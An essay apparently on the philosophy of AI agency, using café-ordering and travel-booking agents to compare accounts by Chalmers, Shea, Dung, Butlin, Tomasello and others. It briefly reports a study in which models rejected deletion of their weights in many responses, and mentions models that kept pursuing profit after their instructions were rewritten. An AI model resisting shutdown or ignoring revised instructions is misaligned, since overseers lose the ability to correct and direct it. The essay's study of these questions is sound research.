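*Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent that runs on one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models. The model retains nothing from one session to the next. For each call to the model, the software assembles a new text containing a description of Ada's identity, including eleven values, and relevant records of earlier sessions. Ada's identity and memory are therefore stored outside the model's weights, and the same set-up could run on a different model.

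Suppose the café owner asks an agent built like Ada to keep her stocked with coffee beans for no more than £200 a month. On Monday it orders beans for £120, and the software saves a record of the order and the limit. On Wednesday the supplier emails to say that it has run out and refunded the money. The email starts a new conversation, the software retrieves Monday's record, and the agent orders beans for £150 from another supplier.

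The second order compensates for the failure of the first. It also requires integration, because the agent has to combine the limit, the record and the news of the refund. Without the refund, the two orders would come to £270. And the orders fit together over time, which is coordination. But whether the evaluator finds each mark depends on what she counts as the system:

| What she tests | Coordination | Integration | Compensation |
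|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | None from Monday to Wednesday | Only of what is in the current text | Only within the current text |
| The character | Only if its conversations share records | None by itself | None by itself |
| Wednesday's conversation | Among its own steps | Of the record, the email and the prices | For an order it didn't place |
| The model with its tools and memory | Across both days | Of the record, the email and the prices | For its own failed order |

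The trained model is a fixed set of numbers, and Monday's order didn't change them. The character is a description, which can't correct anything until a model acts on it. The same character could also appear in two conversations that don't share records, and both might replace the missing beans. Monday's conversation ended before anything went wrong, so it had nothing to compensate for.

The unit could also be a group. Suppose the owner has a second agent that keeps her spending down by cancelling any order over £100. The first agent reorders the beans, the second cancels the order, and the first tries another supplier. Each compensates for the other's interference, so each does well when the evaluator tests it alone, but the pair is so badly coordinated that the café has no coffee.

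#### Choosing the unit

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation and memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. Different machines may produce successive replies, but *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* points out that an online shopping cart is just as real when it runs on many machines. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks it is a dead end to ask where the thing we talk to is physically located.

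Anyone judging guidance needs to know which parts contribute to it, and can find out by changing them. If someone edits Monday's record to say "tea" and the agent orders tea on Wednesday, the record was helping to carry the goal. Cutting off the electricity would stop the agent without redirecting it, so the electricity only supports the agent, as the liver supports a person who is working to make money. By this test, the unit in the café example includes the record as well as the model. Chalmers could agree, if he counts both conversations as one thread because the record connects them.

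The test needs a limit, because a new request from the owner would also redirect the agent, and she isn't part of it. A rough rule is to include whatever still maintains the goal after she has left. If she has to point out every failed order, she and the agent are compensating together. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, think that some pairings of a person with a language model go beyond tool use and come closer to forming intentions jointly.

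*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that stored information can affect the model's next action only if it is in what the model is currently reading, so storing a goal isn't enough for it to guide the system. If the software failed to retrieve the £200 limit on Wednesday, the limit would have no effect on the order, even though it was still in the system's memory.

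Asking the system what it is doesn't settle the matter either. For *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models to identify with their weights, with a single running instance, or with their weights, tools and memory together. Models trained to identify with the combination rejected the deletion of their weights in 19 to 70% of responses. Four of the five models tested rejected it less often than when they were trained to identify with the weights alone. The answers depended on the training, so they are poor evidence of where the system's boundaries lie.

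### Unity of purpose

The two café agents pursue their goals competently but get in each other's way. The same thing can happen inside a single system. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea (2025) argues that such conflict affects whether the system is an agent.

He distinguishes outcome-directedness from goal-directedness. A system is outcome-directed if its behaviour tends to bring about certain outcomes, whatever happens inside it. It is goal-directed if it has real internal representations of goals and uses them to produce its behaviour. The scores based only on AI systems' behaviour measure outcome-directedness, while experiments that change a model's activations test for goal-directedness.

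Suppose an AI system books someone's travel and aims to save both money and time. On Monday it pays £60 extra for a train that arrives an hour sooner. On Tuesday it saves £30 by taking a coach that arrives three hours later. If it had made the opposite choice each day, the traveller would have saved £30 and two hours of travel. The system has undermined both its aims, even though each choice served one of them.

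Someone who attributes goals from behaviour will have trouble with this system. Monday's choice makes sense only if an hour is worth at least £60, and Tuesday's only if it is worth no more than £10. No stable trade-off between the goals predicts both choices. So behaviour-based accounts already require some coherence, because without it the behaviour has no pattern to support attributing goals.

A realist about representation can identify the two goals separately. She might find one internal state that represents a low price and another that represents an early arrival, and show by experiment that each affects the bookings. This would show that both goals are real and help to steer the system, but not how well they work together. Shea concludes that realist accounts of agency must also require coherence and mechanisms that maintain it.

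An agent need not be perfectly coherent. Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree and says that a good deal of incoherence is normal in people. His example is someone at a buffet who wants to eat but also wants his friends' respect, and who holds back because he weighs the two in a fairly stable way. A thermostat has only one goal, so it needs nothing to stop its goals from undermining each other. The need for something that does this grows as a system acquires more goals and more ways of pursuing them. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* similarly suggests that the hardest thing to explain about animals may be how their competing objectives work together.

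Behaviour-based accounts guarantee coherence only across the behaviour the observer considers. An evaluator who saw only Monday's booking would conclude that the system valued time, and one who saw only Tuesday's would conclude that it valued money. The maximum-entropy score has this limitation because it measures one candidate goal in one set of circumstances, so the system could score well for a different goal each day.

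A system may also behave coherently just because its goals never conflict. To find out whether anything is keeping it coherent, the evaluator has to create conflicts. She could offer the travel system the same trade-off between money and time several times, in different words, at the start of a long job and near the end, and work out the value of an hour implied by each choice. She should keep the traveller's circumstances the same during this test, because paying £60 to save an hour is sensible on the way to a job interview. Then she could tell the system that the traveller is in a hurry. If the value had stayed roughly stable and now rose across all its choices, some mechanism would probably be weighing the goals against each other.

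The mechanism could be part of the model or part of the software around it. If both café agents had to consult a shared budget before ordering or cancelling anything, they would stop undoing each other's work. The pair would then be a better candidate for being a single agent, even though neither model had changed.

### What different accounts require

#### Profiles instead of verdicts

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, doesn't think there is always a useful answer to the question of which of two systems is more of an agent. He describes a system by its place on five dimensions:

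- Goal-directedness: at the minimal level, attributing goals to the system helps us predict what it does. At a high level, it chooses actions by working out what they lead to and how valuable those outcomes are.
- Autonomy: it starts its own activity and, at a high level, relies on what it has learned more than on what its designers built in.
- Efficacy: it affects the world without someone else having to act on its output.
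- Planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons that it can reflect on and endorse or reject.

Minimal goal-directedness comes before the other four, because a system without any goal isn't an agent. Dung thinks that a language model on its own meets this condition, since we can predict it well by supposing that it aims at accurate text prediction. But it waits for a prompt and produces only text, so it lacks autonomy and efficacy. Tools can give it some efficacy, so the verdict again depends on whether we assess the model alone or together with its tools.

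Profiles are useful for comparing a cat with a coding agent. The cat starts its own activity and acquires new preferences over its life, while the coding agent may plan further ahead. On Dung's view, one system is more of an agent overall than another only if it ranks at least as high on every dimension and higher on some, so neither the cat nor the coding agent is more of an agent overall.

Two of the dimensions, autonomy and efficacy, fit poorly with the question of guidance. A timer that prompted a model every morning would arguably give it minimal autonomy without changing how it steers anything. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, have less agency because they lack efficacy, but such a person can still work through a long argument and correct mistakes along the way. The profile also does not include coherence as a separate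 dimension. Planning encourages coherence, but the travel system could plan each journey well and still be inconsistent from one day to the next.

Chai and Railton also use several dimensions in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper (2025, updated July 2026). They list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A sponge larva that swims toward light and finds a place to settle has some of these, as does a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room, and Chai and Railton count both as agents of a very limited kind. A grain of sand might follow the same path as the larva, but it has none of the capacities.

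Dung treats his other four dimensions as conceptually independent, whereas Chai and Railton stress how their capacities work together. An agent expects something to happen, acts, notices that the result is different, and revises its expectations. Their approach is closer to what the three marks test for, because a system could have a good memory, a good planner and a good error detector and still fail to use the errors it detects to revise its plan.

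#### Learning what actions lead to

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that a system is an agent only if it produces some of its outputs as a result of learning that is sensitive to their instrumental value, meaning what those outputs make possible later.

He contrasts two systems. AlexNet learned to label images. After each image it received the correct label, and its answer had no effect on which image came next. DQN learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. It received the score and the next screen, and its moves affected what it would see and could do next. To play well, it had to learn that a move could be worth making even if it scored nothing at the time.

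DQN learned this by comparing its estimates at successive steps. Q(s, a) is the total reward it expects after taking action a in state s. After each move, it adjusts this estimate in the direction of the error

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is what DQN expects to gain from its best move in the position it has now reached, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a move scores nothing but leads to a position from which DQN expects to gain 10. If γ is 0.9 and the current estimate for the move is 0, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate rises, and DQN becomes more likely to make the move because of what it leads to.

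DQN is a model-free learner, like a rat pressing a lever from habit. Butlin still counts it as an agent, and says his account isn't meant to capture the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) would presumably exclude DQN, because it treats the ability to model the possible outcomes of one's own actions as essential to agency. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that systems that do search ahead with such a model can act for reasons. Dung replies that this shows only a high level of goal-directedness. He thinks acting for a reason involves beliefs of one's own and, at least in people, often the ability to reflect on the reason.

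In 2022 Butlin concluded that foundation models, meaning language models trained only on text, aren't agents. In that training a model predicts the next word and then receives the real one, so its predictions never affect its next input. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, including on long tasks in which a model uses tools and receives the results. That kind of training seems to meet Butlin's conditions for agency, which means many current AI agents probably qualify.

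It is less clear whether a model is an agent when its training rewards only single answers. If each word counts as an output, early words affect what the model can write later, and the model can learn to exploit this. If the whole answer counts as one output, the training is more like choosing between slot machines, where the model learns which choice brings the most reward but doesn't change the situation it faces next. Butlin says that systems trained only on such problems generally aren't agents.

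Because Butlin's account depends on history, two systems that behave identically can differ in agency. Suppose someone records what DQN does in every situation and trains another network to copy it, showing it DQN's move as the correct answer each time, just as AlexNet was shown the correct label. The copy would behave as DQN does, but on Butlin's view it wouldn't be an agent, because its own learning was never sensitive to the results of its moves. He says a perfect replica of a person that formed by chance in a swamp wouldn't be an agent at first either.

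Tests for the three marks can't distinguish a system from a copy that behaves the same way but has a different history. A replica of a barista would catch a sliding mug as well as the original. The issue also arises in practice, because companies often train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones. Frankfurt's complaint about causal theories applies to Butlin's account too, since it focuses on what came before the behaviour. Still, a system's history is useful evidence about how it would behave in situations that nobody has tested. For example, a network trained only to copy DQN's moves in ordinary games may fail when the game changes.

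#### Feedback control

The psychologist Michael Tomasello sees agency as a way of regulating behaviour. His *Agency and Intentionality* (2025) describes psychological agents as feedback control systems that pursue goals, make informed decisions about how to pursue them in the current situation, and monitor whether their actions are working. In a book on agency, quoted in emptywheel's *free will agency and evolution* (2023), he also says that an agent must go beyond a "one-to-one mapping between perception and action". It must be able to choose whether to act, sometimes with the help of executive processes such as inhibition.

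On this description, feedback alone doesn't make a system an agent. A simple thermostat compares the temperature with a target, but it has only one response to each reading. A language model can respond to the same problem in many ways, but we need separate evidence that it pursues a goal and monitors its progress. Llama-3.3-70B used its own output as feedback when it returned to its topic, but this happened too rarely to be more than weak evidence of the monitoring Tomasello describes.

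With tools, the model also gets feedback from the world. In the café, the supplier's email shows that the first order failed, and the model can compare this with the goal of having beans. But the feedback arrives only between actions. The barista can redirect his hand while it is moving, whereas the model can't adjust an order it has already sent and has to correct it by placing a new one.

In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello (2025) suggests that AI researchers could learn from the evolution of agency. The ancestors of humans had a series of increasingly complex ways of regulating behaviour, and humans then began to act together and coordinate through language. His book *The Evolution of Agency* names four stages: early vertebrates were goal-directed agents, the first mammals were intentional ones, the first apes were rational ones, and the first humans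 shared their agency with one another.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes brains as built to control behaviour, with prediction as a by-product, and language-model agents as built to predict and then adapted for control. It argues that this creates a bottleneck between the model and the software that runs it. The café agent would run into this bottleneck if the software recorded the refund but never passed that record to the model.

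The order in which a system's parts were built doesn't settle whether it is an agent now. If the agent stopped correcting its orders when an evaluator blocked the supplier's email, and resumed when the evaluator restored it, feedback would be controlling the orders, whatever the model first learned to do. The system's history does suggest looking for failures at the boundary between the model and its software.

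### Whose goals they are

Even if the café agent regulates its behaviour well, someone could object that it has no goals of its own. The owner wanted the beans, and the agent's developers trained it to do what people ask.

The best version of this objection comes from biology. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, describes views on which an organism's goals are its own because they help keep it alive. A bacterium dies without food, so finding food matters to the bacterium itself. The café agent, however, is just as well off whether or not the beans arrive. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* argues against treating language models as morally responsible on the related ground that their outputs aren't commitments they own. Even if that objection succeeds, a model could still guide what it does, since spiders guide their walking and nobody holds them responsible for it.

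People often adopt goals from others. The barista reaches for a mug because a customer ordered coffee, and the pianist plays a sonata that someone else wrote, perhaps because a teacher assigned it. Chai and Railton observe that people acquire most of their goals through social learning. They accept that people set most final goals for current AI systems and that the systems choose only subgoals and plans.

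A defender of the biological view can answer that the barista took over the goal for reasons of his own. He could refuse the order or quit, and the borrowed goal is connected to needs that nobody assigned to him, because his wages pay for food and rent. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that guidance depends on survival. A hunger striker guides her actions toward a goal that may kill her. The defender has to say that she can have such a goal only because she is a living thing with needs, but then the biological view no longer explains why this particular goal is hers.

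A designer can also give a system the goal of maintaining itself, for example by building a robot that looks for a charging point whenever its battery runs low. If this is enough to give the robot goals of its own, then a system's own goals can come from a designer. If it isn't enough because the robot doesn't produce and repair its own body as organisms do, then the requirement is that agents be alive or very like living things. There may be good reasons for that requirement, but they would need to support the claim that only such systems can steer themselves, and the marks don't support it.

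Butlin's account falls between these positions. Designers choose the reward in reinforcement learning, but he thinks the resulting goal belongs to the whole system, because it learned to produce its outputs for what they contribute to reward. His account applies less clearly to a goal given in a prompt, because the café agent presumably never trained on this café's coffee supply. Perhaps its goal is to carry out instructions well, and getting the beans is only a means to that. If so, it should stop ordering beans as soon as the owner tells it to, much as the barista stops reaching for the mug when the customer changes her order.

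It is more useful to ask what a system now does with a goal than where the goal came from. The barista has made the customer's order his own to the extent that he keeps working on it when she looks away, weighs it against other orders, and drops it if he learns she has left. An evaluator can check for the same things in an AI system. The models that kept pursuing profit after researchers rewrote their instructions persisted with a goal but did not adjust it in response to the new instructions.

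### What the human case implies

Buehler's account covers only actual human beings, so it can't rule out that an AI system built differently is an agent. Wong points out that most theories of action try to generalise from the inner workings of clear cases of agents. Engineers can build systems with no biological precedent, so this method may miss a kind of guidance that no animal has. Dung wants an account of agency to allow for very different underlying structures, just as children and adults can both be agents although their brains differ.

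A system's resemblance to the human one doesn't show that it is an agent either. Developers can give a system components called "planner" and "working memory", but the names don't show that the components do what their human counterparts do. Even a component that did hold information for later might have no influence on the system's actions.

It would be better to look for what executive control does in people, which is to adjust many processes to serve the current goal, given what the person believes and wants. In an AI agent, the model and the software may share this work. Suppose the café agent switches suppliers after three failed attempts. The model may have judged that the first supplier was unreliable, or a programmer may have written a rule to switch after three failures. The behaviour is the same and could be useful either way, but the rule resembles the reflex that regulates the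 birder's blood pressure.

An evaluator could test whether the agent is following a fixed rule or using what it reads by giving it a reason not to switch suppliers. If the supplier posts a notice that its website will be working again in five minutes and the beans aren't urgent, an agent following a fixed rule will still switch after the third failure. An agent that uses what it reads should be willing to wait, and should switch at once if the supplier announces that it has closed for good. The evaluator could then ask the agent to order milk from the same supplier. If it has learned from the closure, it will look elsewhere without failing three more times.

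A system could pass these tests without a unified self. Chai and Railton think current AI agents lack one, but they compare such agents with corporations, which can pursue goals, follow rules and outlive their members without a single mind. Shea's requirement is compatible with this, because unity of purpose doesn't require unity of consciousness. A company has budgets and managers partly to stop its departments from undermining one another. If the departments do so anyway, the company becomes less of an agent, however capable each department is.
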